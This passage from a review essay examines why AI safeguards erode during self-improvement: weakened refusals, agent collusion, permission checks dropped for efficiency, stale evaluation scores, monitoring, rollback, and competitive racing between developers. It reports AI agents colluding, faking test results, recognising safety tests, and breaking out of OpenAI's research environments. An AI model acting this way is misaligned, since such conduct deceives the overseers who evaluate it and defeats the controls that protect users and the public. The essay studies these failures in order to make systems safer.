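Refusals can hardly have lowered the coding scores that the loop selected for, because ordinary exercises give a model almost no occasion to refuse. Reducing any penalty for refusing would therefore not help here. The winning workflow wrote three answers and then picked one, and the picking step sometimes preferred a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. If each answer had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the picking step always preferred an answer that was not a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three answers did, or 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. This is close to the observed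 5.6%, though that may be a coincidence, since one model tends to refuse the same requests each time. Even so, selecting for a better coding score can weaken refusals as a by-product. Telling the picking step to consider safety raised refusals to 13.1%.

### When breaking a rule pays

Lin and colleagues cite *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that safety can collapse suddenly. In that study, agents received a running history of their past choices and rewards, and their behaviour changed only because this history was part of each new prompt. The models' weights stayed fixed, and there was no selection between versions of the agents.

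In the single-agent experiment, an agent could solve a mathematics problem with a coding tool, for a charge of 0.7 units, or by reasoning alone, for 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one.

The researchers trained some of the models to use the tool. They then gave them more and more practice on easy problems and tested them on hard ones.

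| Model | Tool use on hard problems, start → round 5 | Accuracy on hard problems, start → round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, without the extra training | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on preferred and rejected examples | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

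Using the tool less left the agents worse off on hard problems by their own scoring. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the average return on a hard problem after charges fell from about 2.47 units to 1.97. The high charge for using the tool may have started the decline, which then spread because the agent had learned from easy problems that the tool was not worth the charge and carried that habit over to hard problems where it was.

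The decline was also steadier than "tipping" suggests. That model lost roughly a fifth of its remaining tool use in each round, with no apparent threshold. Using a calculator-like tool is more a matter of reliability than safety, so the experiment is only a proxy for the loss of a real safeguard.

An experiment on groups comes closer to testing whether an incentive causes the change. In each of three rounds, eight agents decided whether to collude. If enough did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and if too few did, each lost 20%. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. The researchers had trained some of the agents against collusion, and they varied the number of colluders needed for collusion to succeed.

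Collusion spread from round to round when it required only two or four colluders, but declined and often nearly vanished when it required six or eight. The models and their training were the same in both cases, and the direction of change depended on whether breaking the rule was advantageous.

The threshold matters so much because it changes how often collusion succeeds. An agent that colludes breaks even on average if it succeeds half the time. With a threshold of four, the best-trained agents colluded in 35.7% of cases at the start. If each agent decided independently at that rate, a colluder would find at least three partners among the other seven about 48% of the time, which is close to break-even. At the same rate but with a threshold of six, it would find at least five partners only about 6% of the time. Near break-even, the remaining agents can start colluding after one lucky success.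 In one game, five agents colluded in the first round, then seven, then all eight.

These percentages appear to come from only 56 decisions, made by eight agents in seven games. The agents' behaviour also depended entirely on the history they were shown, so clearing it would presumably restore their first-round caution.

A third experiment by Han and colleagues shows that the effects of training can last. Groups of agents bargained over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to raise it and others to lower it. The untrained Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly acted against their roles as the rounds went on. A model that the researchers had trained to follow its role committed few violations throughout.

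### Small shifts that add up over rounds of training

The steepest decline happened without any selection. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studied self-distillation, in which a model (the student) learns from a copy of itself that sees extra information (the teacher). In the recursive form, the updated student becomes the next teacher.

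The extra information was a harmless remark, such as a word of praise. The training requests were harmful, but both models initially refused them or answered safely, so the first answers they learned from were safe. The researchers measured the effect with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests not used in training. Compliance rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3, two models with 14 billion weights each. With the same remark, compliance reached 47% to 57% when the students learned from their own answers instead of the teacher's. This smaller effect fits the earlier finding that models forget less when they train on their own current outputs.

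Scores in mathematics and instruction-following did not fall, even though a safeguard was nearly gone. This matches what the ratchet claim predicts, and a developer who tested only abilities would have missed the loss of the safeguard.

The strength of the study is its set of comparisons, which narrow down the cause.

| What the researchers changed | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Nothing: harmless remark, teacher updated each time | Rose sharply |
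| Teacher stayed frozen at the original model | Did not rise |
| Ordinary training on the original safe answers | Fell slightly |
| Remark told the model not to help | Fell or stayed about the same |
| Random harmless requests in place of harmful ones | Did not rise |
| Specially selected harmless requests | Rose |

Ordinary training on the safe answers had no such effect, so the answers alone did not cause the decline. It required repeatedly replacing the teacher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesize that the remark slightly shifts the first few words of an answer and that each round amplifies the shift. Fu and colleagues found that a frozen teacher with safety instructions also had its main effect at the start of an answer, but it made models safer. This family of methods can therefore strengthen or weaken a safeguard, depending on the teacher's input and whether the teacher changes.

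This result is a side effect of training that accumulates over rounds. Selection for better performance can't explain it, because the loop accepted every update and never compared two versions. Lowering the safety tax (the performance lost to safety constraints) would therefore not prevent it.

The 94% and 97% figures are closer to worst cases than to typical outcomes, because for each condition the researchers reported the stage of training at which their two measures of harmful behaviour were jointly highest on a separate set of questions. With still longer training, the models began to produce nonsense, so their capabilities did not persist indefinitely either. The random harmless requests, which are closest to what a developer might use without thinking about safety, did no damage in preliminary tests. The harmless requests that the researchers found by searching for ones that would weaken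 refusals raised compliance to 70% in Phi-4 and to 53% or 83% in Qwen3, depending on whose answers the student learned from.

The effect grew with size across six Qwen3 models. Compliance fell in the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test larger models and leave open whether the effect would occur in a loop that trains a model to code better.

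### Does safety have to vanish in isolation?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to a social network for AI agents, argues that designers of agent societies face a trilemma. They must give up at least one of three properties: continuous self-improvement, complete isolation from human correction, and safety that stays constant. This is a much stronger claim than an experimental finding that safety declined in particular systems, because it implies that safety must decline in any agent society with the first two properties.

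Their theory represents human safety standards as an ideal distribution of outputs, which gives each possible text the probability it ought to have. A system is isolated if its next state depends only on its present state and receives no new information about that ideal. Let *S* be the standard and *X*ₜ the system in generation *t*. Then

*I*(*S*; *X*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*S*; *X*ₜ)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem. Reworking a message can't add information about its source.

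The inequality correctly rules out a rise in information, but it allows information to stay constant. An isolated system that copies its safety rules exactly and changes only its tools keeps all the information it began with, however many generations it runs. To prove that safety must vanish, Wang and colleagues would also need to show why each update loses information.

Knowing a standard is also different from obeying it. Suppose a standard either permits or forbids an action, with equal probability, and the founder knows which. A descendant that always does the opposite of what the standard requires still has all the information but is never safe. A descendant that has forgotten the standard but never takes the action never violates it. Performance can even improve in isolation. AlphaZero became better at chess by playing against itself, because the rules it started with already determined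 which moves were good. An isolated system might likewise work out the consequences of a safety rule more fully than its founder did.

The theorem also applies to any outside standard, including correct mathematics or the behaviour of real software. If isolation had to destroy information about safety, it would also have to destroy information about those subjects, and skills would erode along with safeguards. The inequality alone therefore does not support the claim that capabilities persist while safety constraints are lost.

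An asymmetry does appear when a loop has an outside test of coding but none of safety. A coding benchmark brings in new information about which programs work, so the loop's information about coding can rise while its information about safety can only stay level or fall. This is the most useful reading of the theorem for the ratchet claim, and it means the asymmetry depends on what the fitness signal measures.

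Wang and colleagues also expect a loss because a system trained on a limited sample of its own output develops blind spots. If a behaviour makes up a share *p* of the output, a sample of *N* texts contains no example of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 texts and a sample of 5,000, the probability is about 61%. Without an example, the next round of training does nothing to maintain the behaviour. This is drift and, as in Muller's ratchet, nothing restores what is lost. It threatens rare skills as well as rare safeguards, such as a refusal that few requests trigger. But the network may still retain a behaviour that is missing from the sample, as it often does with facts that it seems to have forgotten.

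The evidence from Moltbook is mainly descriptive. Wang and colleagues observed agents that agreed with one another on false claims, agents that resisted harmful requests less as conversations grew longer, and exchanges that fell into repetitive loops. Without a similar community that received outside correction, these observations can't show that isolation was the cause. Wang and colleagues also report that safety declined in two closed self-improving systems. That agrees with their prediction, but two systems can't establish that the decline is inevitable, because others might avoid it.

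### Which causes the evidence supports

The table sorts the findings by the cause that best fits each design.

| Study | Finding | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | Programs that ignored an unenforced budget scored better and won | Selection against a cost |
| Zelikman and colleagues | Rewritten programs often lacked the budget limits | Drift |
| Zelikman and colleagues | 0.42% of GPT-4's proposals left out the sandbox | Unknown, as no selection followed |
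| Zhang and colleagues | An agent with a perfect score still had the fault | Faulty measure |
| Shao and colleagues | Safety fell as models trained themselves | Side effect of training |
| Shao and colleagues | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% with coding notes | Side effect of memory |
| Shao and colleagues | An agent gave refunds to earn high ratings | Faulty measure |
| Shao and colleagues | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% with a new workflow | By-product of selection for coding |
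| Han and colleagues | Use of a costly tool fell, even where it paid | Cost, plus unrepresentative experience |
| Han and colleagues | Collusion spread only when it was easy | Reward for breaking the rule |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests rose to 94% and 97% | Side effect of recursive training |
| Wang and colleagues | Safety declined in closed systems | Drift, according to their theory |

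Only one of the six studies describes a loop that selected versions because they escaped the disadvantage imposed by a limit, and it gives no numbers. The collusion game shows that an incentive can reverse the direction of change, but it has no lineage of versions for selection to act on. The experiments provide good evidence that safeguards are lost during self-improvement, but very little for the explanation that Lin and colleagues put first, that evolution removes safeguards because they are a disadvantage.

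An experiment could separate the causes of safeguard loss by comparing three groups of lineages that start from the same founder with the same safeguard. In the first group, the loop would keep whichever version scores higher. In the second, it would choose at random among the versions that still work. In the third, it would again keep the higher scorer, but the researchers would first add back any points lost because of the safeguard, for example by stopping the clock during permission checks.

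If all three groups lost the safeguard equally fast, drift or a side effect of training would be the likely cause, since selection would be ruled out. If the first group lost it faster than the other two, the cause would be the disadvantage of keeping the safeguard. If the first and third groups lost it equally fast, and both faster than the second, the loss would be a by-product of selection for something else, as seems to have happened in the workflow experiment. A safety test not used in selection would show whether a version only appeared to have kept the safeguard.

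Such an experiment would need many runs if losses are rare. Suppose lineages lose the safeguard in 0.42% of generations under random choice, the rate at which GPT-4's proposals dropped the sandbox, and twice as often under selection. Researchers would need about 5,600 generations per group, or 70 runs of 80 rounds, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single run of that length took Zhang and colleagues about two weeks. If the two rates were 5% and 10%, about 430 generations per group would be enough, or five to six runs.

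## Whether checks, rollback and fixed constraints stop the loss

When a lineage loses a safeguard, the damage depends on how soon something restores it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* reports the most detailed experiments on restoration. In these experiments, a language model called the editor rewrites small programs over many generations, usually to make them run more efficiently, and the programs must still respect permissions. The editor never changes.

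### A stored permission that becomes unsafe

In one task, the founder requests permission from a service before every protected action. Each request takes 12 units and each action takes 1. The editor can reduce this total by having the program store the answer and request permission again only if the version number of its access token has changed. Checking the version number takes 1 unit, so a repeated action takes 2 units instead of 13 when the number hasn't changed. The shortcut passes every test because, under the initial rules, a change in permission also changes the version number.

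Then the service introduces delegated permission, in which an agent's right to act depends on a grant further up the chain. When the service withdraws that grant, the agent loses its permission, but its token keeps the same version number. The program with the shortcut therefore keeps acting on its stored answer. The founder remains correct because it still checks the agent's permission every time.

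The researchers ran this task and a similar one 72 times with three editors, and changed the rules after four generations. Of the 24 programs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 were unsafe. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to produce programs that missed permitted work. The programs from Qwen3 Coder, a smaller model, and all the founders stayed correct. Thorough testing at the start did not help, because the unsafe programs had passed every test that existed then.

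Each run then continued from the same program in several ways. When the editor kept revising the current program and the loop applied the new tests, no unsafe program was still running one generation later. When the loop instead picked programs from an archive by their scores from before the change, 22 runs stayed unsafe for all six remaining generations. That made 132 unsafe choices, and in 123 of them a new program that passed the tests was already available.

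Ordinary editing could repair these programs almost at once, so the selection rule caused the ratchet. The chance of restoring safety in a given generation was close to 1 under the first rule and zero under the second.

### Scores that nobody refreshed

The same fault appeared in existing search software. The researchers ran 48 searches using OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code, and functions taken from the Darwin Gödel Machine. GPT-5.6 Sol or Sonnet edited the programs, and the rules changed after round 8. With scores from before the change, 22 searches were still choosing an unsafe program at round 100, although each of their archives contained a correct one.

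In one of these searches, the loop kept choosing a program from round 3 with a stored score of 0.108, even though that program would have scored zero under the new rules and the archive held correct programs from rounds 9 and 13. When the researchers refreshed the scores at round 20, the loop switched to the round 13 program before the editor had written anything new.

The table shows the 48 searches after 60 rounds. The independent tests combined events in ways that the loop's own tests did not.

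| Stored scores | Unsafe, loop's tests | Fully correct, loop's tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed at round 20 | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After permissions changed, checking request A updated the shared number, and the program then treated its old decision on request B as current. No test in the loop combined requests in that order.

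All 22 failures involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In a further experiment with Casbin, a real program for enforcing access rules, unsafe programs survived because of old scores when Sonnet was the editor, and 12 of 24 searches ended unsafe. Which editor is at risk evidently depends on the task.

The researchers also read the code of other self-improving systems to see how common the fault might be. The functions from the Darwin Gödel Machine do not refresh scores when the tests change, and neither does the selection step of SICA, another self-improving coding agent. The researchers did not run SICA, so they showed that it has the weakness, but not that the weakness has caused harm.

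### When every candidate fails

A loop can detect that its current version is unsafe and still keep it running. In these experiments, each generation has three candidates: the current version and two proposed revisions. Let *A* be the set of candidates that pass the tests. The keep rule is

next version = the best version in *A*, if *A* contains any

next version = the current version, if *A* is empty

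The second line is the flaw. The current version has just failed its tests, but it wins by default because the proposals failed too.

To isolate this rule, the researchers took 42 programs that had already become unsafe and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet each propose two repairs per program. The current program and both repairs all failed in 6 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 with Sonnet. Keeping the current program restored safety in none of these cases, and falling back to the founder restored it in all of them. The design guaranteed both results, because the current program was already unsafe and the founder was correct from the start. The frequency of these failures is more informative, at 14 of 84 cases, or one in six.

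The loss can last much longer with a weaker editor. In 198 runs that began with correct programs, an unsafe version ran in 346 generations after full testing had begun. Each time, the loop had rejected every candidate and kept running the previous generation's code. Qwen3 Coder accounted for 345 of those generations.

The fallback version also has to pass the current tests. In each of 72 runs, the researchers found the latest program that had passed all the old tests, and 20 of these programs were unsafe under the new rules. In another experiment, a new requirement made every earlier program wrong, including the founder, so the only safe choice was to pause until a repair passed. That took one generation in 23 of 24 runs and two in the other. A short pause does no harm in a test, but a system that controls a power grid can't simply stop.

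Recovery also depended on which program the editor revised. Three editors (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder) worked on the 42 unsafe programs. After six generations, 14 runs were still unsafe when the editors revised the failed program, compared with only one when they revised the founder. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet repaired nearly all of the programs either way, so starting from the founder matters most for editors that struggle to find the fault.

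### What full testing costs

The largest experiment tested whether a loop could stay safe while making programs more efficient. It compared several methods on four kinds of permission task, with 288 runs of 12 generations for each method. In the first two rows of the table, the loop used only half of its tests until generation 4.

| Method | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Running cost saved |
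|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the current program | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Revise the founder | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Use all tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |
| Roll back to a version that passes current tests | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Block unauthorised actions from outside the program | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |

Full testing kept more than two thirds of the savings of the least careful method, and some of that method's savings came from skipping necessary checks. In the tasks that required a user's consent, 60 of the 61 steps from a safe program to an unsafe one also made the program cheaper. This quantifies the mechanism that Lin and colleagues describe, in which selection removes safeguards because they add overhead. But the loop favoured cheaper programs, so many harmless changes probably lowered the cost too. When the researchers asked the editors for clearer code, 30 of 72 consent runs still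 ended unsafe, compared with 48 when they asked for cheaper code.

Once a program had become unsafe, cost mattered much less. Cost stayed the same in 564 of the 626 generations in which an unsafe consent program ran. Most of these failures may have begun because they saved money, but so many lasted because of the keep rule.

The savings in the table don't count the computation used for testing. If each version handles only one standard batch of requests before the next revision, testing uses more computation than it saves. With 100 batches per version, full testing and running together use 63% as much computation as running the founder, and with 10,000 batches they use 60%. These figures imply that testing saves more than it uses after about six batches. There would therefore be a reason to skip tests in a loop that revises its programs very quickly.

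### Watching for gradual change

The permission experiments ask whether a program breaks a rule. SAHOO, the framework that Sahoo and colleagues tested on 189 tasks, also tries to catch slow change. It has three safeguards:

- **A drift index** compares each revised answer with the first one in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical distribution. The run stops if the combined score passes a threshold of 0.44.
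- **Constraint checks** measure the share of fixed rules that an answer obeys, such as writing valid code or not inventing facts.
- **A regression estimate** gives the probability that the next round will undo earlier gains.

Quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The answers broke no rules in coding or mathematics, but they had 170 violations in truthfulness, 91 of which were fabrications. Broken rules stop the run only when the model obeys none of the rules, so it could invent a fact and keep revising.

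Sahoo and colleagues also measured the gain in quality per unit of drift. The ratio was close to 1 at first, fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third round, then levelled off. They conclude that later gains sacrifice more alignment, and suggest stopping after five to seven rounds.

This conclusion is tentative, partly because drift is not necessarily harmful. An answer that corrects a mistake has to differ from the first answer. The reported ratios are also hard to reproduce. In truthfulness, the average gain was 0.026 and the average drift 0.354, which gives a ratio of 0.07, but the paper reports 0.60. And SAHOO revises answers without changing the model, so it can't show whether these safeguards would hold in a system that keeps the changes it makes to itself.

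### Safeguards that the system cannot edit

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal argument for the proposal by Lin and colleagues to keep critical constraints out of the loop's reach. If a program can rewrite all of its own source, some possible series of changes will rewrite any safety rule stored there. Using the program's own evaluator to protect the rule doesn't help, because the program can rewrite the evaluator too. Only something outside the program's write access can protect the rule unconditionally. The proof shows that the rule can be lost but doesn't estimate how often this happens, so a rule in editable code might still last for thousands of generations.

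The last row of the cost table shows runs that directly tested an outside constraint. A check built into the action blocked it unless there was valid permission, whatever the program had decided. No run ended unsafe, but 35 ended with a program that failed to do some permitted work, because blocking a faulty program does not repair it. An outside guard may also make checks inside the program redundant. The lineage could then lose those checks by drift and would be unprotected if someone later removed the guard.

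*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with a stricter boundary. The code that grades its work runs in a separate sandbox, and the system rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte. It also holds back unusually large improvements for review. The boundary protected the tests from editing, but two of the tests that the operator had written were exploitable for a full iteration before they were fixed.

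*Hyperagents* (2026) relies on similar isolation for agents that can rewrite their own method of improvement. It warns that such safeguards may become strained or infeasible as systems grow more capable, but its experiments did not measure this.

A boundary also has to cover the right part of the system. *Layered Mutability* (2026) argues that people can't safely govern a self-modifying agent by watching layers shallower than the ones that drive its behaviour. The paper's experiment is preliminary, but the coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied fits the argument. The agent's notes weakened its refusals, so a gate that inspected only code or weights would have missed the change.

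### When a fixed safeguard becomes outdated

A system can't weaken a check that it can't change, but it may also be unable to correct that check when it is wrong. The permission tests were right until the service changed its rules. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots that learn from their own experience, gives a more extreme case from a system called SEAR. One saved verifier, a program that judges whether an attempt succeeded, was wrong about 91% of the later attempts it passed.

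Someone therefore has to update the checks, and it matters who does it. Ren and colleagues allow an evaluator to evolve, for example by writing harder tests, as long as the agent it judges doesn't control the changes. Gong and colleagues want one party to propose changes and another to approve them. When a change affects the evaluator, the approval should come from an authority that the change can't replace.

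A second evaluator isn't necessarily independent of the first. If each misses 10% of unsafe changes, only 1% will get past both when their errors are unrelated, but 10% will when they share the same blind spots. Gong and colleagues also suggest rescoring saved versions whenever the evaluator changes. If an unchanged version gets a new score under the same test conditions, the difference comes from the evaluator.

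Permissions can go out of date just as tests can. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends permissions that expire, and says that an agent that creates a new capability should not automatically be authorized to use it. If the stored answer in the permission example had expired after an hour, the program could have misused it for at most an hour. Withdrawing a permission as soon as any of its dependencies change is still an open problem.

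### How reliable a gate has to be

Even an up-to-date gate will make mistakes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) asks when a gate could let improvement continue forever and still have some chance of never accepting an unsafe change. Let *δ*ₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change in generation *n*, and *t*ₙ the probability that it accepts a good one. The two conditions are

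Σ *δ*ₙ < ∞ and Σ *t*ₙ = ∞

Suppose the editor proposes an unsafe change in every generation and the gate accepts 1% of them. The chance that none has got through is 37% after 100 generations and almost zero after 1,000. If the gate's rate of accepting unsafe changes instead falls as 0.01/*n*² in generation *n*, the chance that one ever gets through is about 1.6%. The gate has to become stricter this quickly while still accepting enough good changes for improvement to continue. The paper proves that no gate can meet both conditions in some settings and shows how to meet them in others.

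This standard is stricter than many developers need, because an unsafe change can be repaired. If 1% of safe lineages become unsafe in each generation and later checks repair half of the unsafe ones, about 2% of lineages will be unsafe at any time. If later checks repair only 1% of the unsafe ones, half of all lineages will be unsafe. Fast repair can make up for an imperfect gate, but only where a brief failure does no lasting harm.

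### What rollback can undo

Rollback is easiest when the change is in one readable place.

| What changed | What an operator can undo | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A single edit, or the whole version | Notes, tools and data that the faulty version produced |
| Memory | A single note | Summaries and skills based on that note |
| Weights | Only the whole version, by restoring a saved copy | Models trained on the faulty model's output |

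Reversing a code edit can fail if later code depends on it. Changes to memory can also be hard to reverse, because an agent may rewrite a note several times and lose track of where the information came from. Gong and colleagues describe MemTX, a system that records the origin of each memory and what depends on it. An operator can then find the affected skills, but deleting all of them may also remove useful ones.

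Restoring old weights is the least selective option because it removes any dangerous skills and any safeguard improvements the model has gained since those weights were saved. If the agent keeps its newer notes and tools, it may regain some of what the rollback removed.

Gong and colleagues propose a way to test whether a repair has worked. Researchers would introduce a known fault, let the system build on it, and then remove only the fault's original source. They would test for any remaining unsafe behaviour, repair it, and let the system continue improving to see whether the fault returns.

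Rolling back a system does not undo its effects on the outside world. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that rollback restores only the computational state, so the review recommends deciding before any trial begins what a robot may try. Replacing a faulty controller won't stop a power failure that is already spreading, and deleting an agent's message won't remove it from the recipient's memory.

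### What a larger test would need

The permission experiments used small programs, correct founders, written rules and editors that never changed. The researchers also assumed their tests were correct and did not try faulty ones. Under these conditions, none of the 288 runs with full testing ended unsafe, but the true failure rate could still be up to about 1%, even on tasks just like these.

A more realistic trial used simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop to test whether agents would still propose changes after a customer had withdrawn permission. After a delay of four exchanges, the agents did so in 42 of 224 cases at the start and 40 of 224 after six generations. After 12 exchanges, the counts were 21 and 17. The agents made this serious mistake fairly often, but self-improvement did not make it more common.

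A larger test would let a system change its weights, memory, code and editor over hundreds of generations, while people outside the loop changed the rules without warning. One group of lineages would use old scores and the keep rule. A second would use current tests and pause if nothing passed. A third would follow the same procedure as the second but keep its tests and permission checks out of the system's reach. Researchers would count every generation in which an unsafe version ran, using tests written by people who had not seen the loop's tests, and would measure dangerous capabilities separately.

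If the third group stayed safe while its editor became much more capable, the loss of safeguards would look like a design fault that developers can avoid. If its failures became more frequent as the editor improved, that would support Müller and colleagues' view that selecting for ability also weakens control.

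## Whether AI developers and their markets keep or drop safeguards

Commercial AI laboratories run a self-improving process, because they use their current models to help build the next ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It found no sustained doubling in its pace of development.

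A safeguard survives in this loop if managers keep paying for it, and those managers are watching their competitors.

### What a race does to precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to build a powerful AI first. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

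Take two teams that don't know how capable they are, with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, so that each regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Both start with full precautions. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 to it. It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly riskier, which costs it 0.005. It therefore makes the cut, and so does its rival. Further cuts gain less, because winning with an unsafe AI is worth less. At *s* = 0.5 the gain and the cost are equal, and both teams stop with a 50% chance of disaster. In general, teams without this information settle at

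*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

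In these cases, the risk rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much they know about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that knows it has a close rival has more reason to cut precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues describe the repeated small cuts to precautions as a "persistent ratchet effect". But in their model, the same teams would restore those precautions if enmity fell, so the cuts are reversible. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down and that no customer or regulator punishes recklessness.

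### How organisations drift towards accidents

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in 1997 how an organisation can become unsafe without anyone deciding to take more risk. People try small changes in how they work. Managers favour the ones that save money, and staff favour the ones that save effort. Both preferences move the work towards the point where accidents begin, and nobody can see that point in advance. Layers of protection can hide this shift, because skipping one has no visible effect while the others still work.

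One of his examples was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The people who designed the ship, planned the harbour and set the timetable had each made choices that seemed reasonable to them, but together those choices left little margin for a mistake.

Rasmussen's account applies even to a company without rivals. It implies that precautions will loosen in quiet periods and tighten after accidents.

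OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits the second half of that prediction. When its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company was monitoring its internal deployments and frontier training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest released model at the time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the runs it covers.

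*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that retrospective tests suggested the safeguards already used on OpenAI's public products would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had not used them on the runs involved. This only partly supports Rasmussen, because OpenAI does not say that it once protected those runs and later stopped.

### Whether automation favours capabilities

As models do more of the research, the balance between capability and safety may depend on which of the two they are better at researching. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expects automation to speed up capability research much more than safety research. Coding and mathematics have scores that an automated researcher can try to raise. On the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, the best model scored about 20% in 2024, and several passed 85% by early 2026. Honesty and willingness to accept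 correction are harder to define and score.

Models may also recognise safety tests and behave differently in them. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, where probes of the model's internal activity found signs of such recognition in 29% of transcripts. The model mentioned it in only about 1%.

Suppose the capability work and the safety work for a new model each take 12 months. If automation makes the capability work four times faster but the safety work only one and a half times faster, they take 3 months and 8 months. The developer then has to hold a finished model for 5 months or release it before the safety work is done. These numbers are invented, but uneven automation could lengthen the delay that caution requires in this way, even if no one cares less about safety.

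The line between the two kinds of research is less clean than this argument suggests. Lermen says that models can't fake high performance, yet agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine faked test results. And some safety problems do have scores. In 2026, Wen and colleagues reported that Anthropic had run thousands of automated alignment researchers in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Researchers usually measure success by

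(student's score − teacher's score) / (strong model's best score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the strong model could score 80% when trained on correct answers, and the student scores 75%, the method has recovered three quarters of the 20-point gap. An agent can work to raise that fraction just as it can a coding score.

OpenAI's teams of agents had an even clearer goal when they tried to break out of the company's research environments, because they either escaped or didn't. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and that OpenAI then fixed the flaws.

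Automation therefore helps most with work that researchers can score, which includes parts of safety. Lermen's concern still applies to properties that they can't score well. For example, success at weak-to-strong supervision may not carry over to a model that conceals what it is doing.

People may also become unable to keep track of the agents' work. Lermen estimates that in a day, 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens, while 1,000 full-time researchers could read about 100 million words.

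### Commitments that weakened

The clearest loss of a safeguard at a leading developer came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. This is close to what the racing model predicts, since Anthropic's stated reason was the behaviour of rivals.

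In April 2025, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions limit the harm, but if every developer followed the same rule, the least careful one would determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

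Fortune (2025) reported that the same revision made mandatory testing for political disinformation voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the revised framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it announced it would revise the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to the break-in and to the growing abilities of OpenAI's models.

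Other changes are harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's rules for model behaviour now let users override the principle that a model should control its side effects, though he says this may change little in practice, given what users could already do.

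### Pauses and withheld releases

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI repeatedly delayed its own work for the sake of safety.

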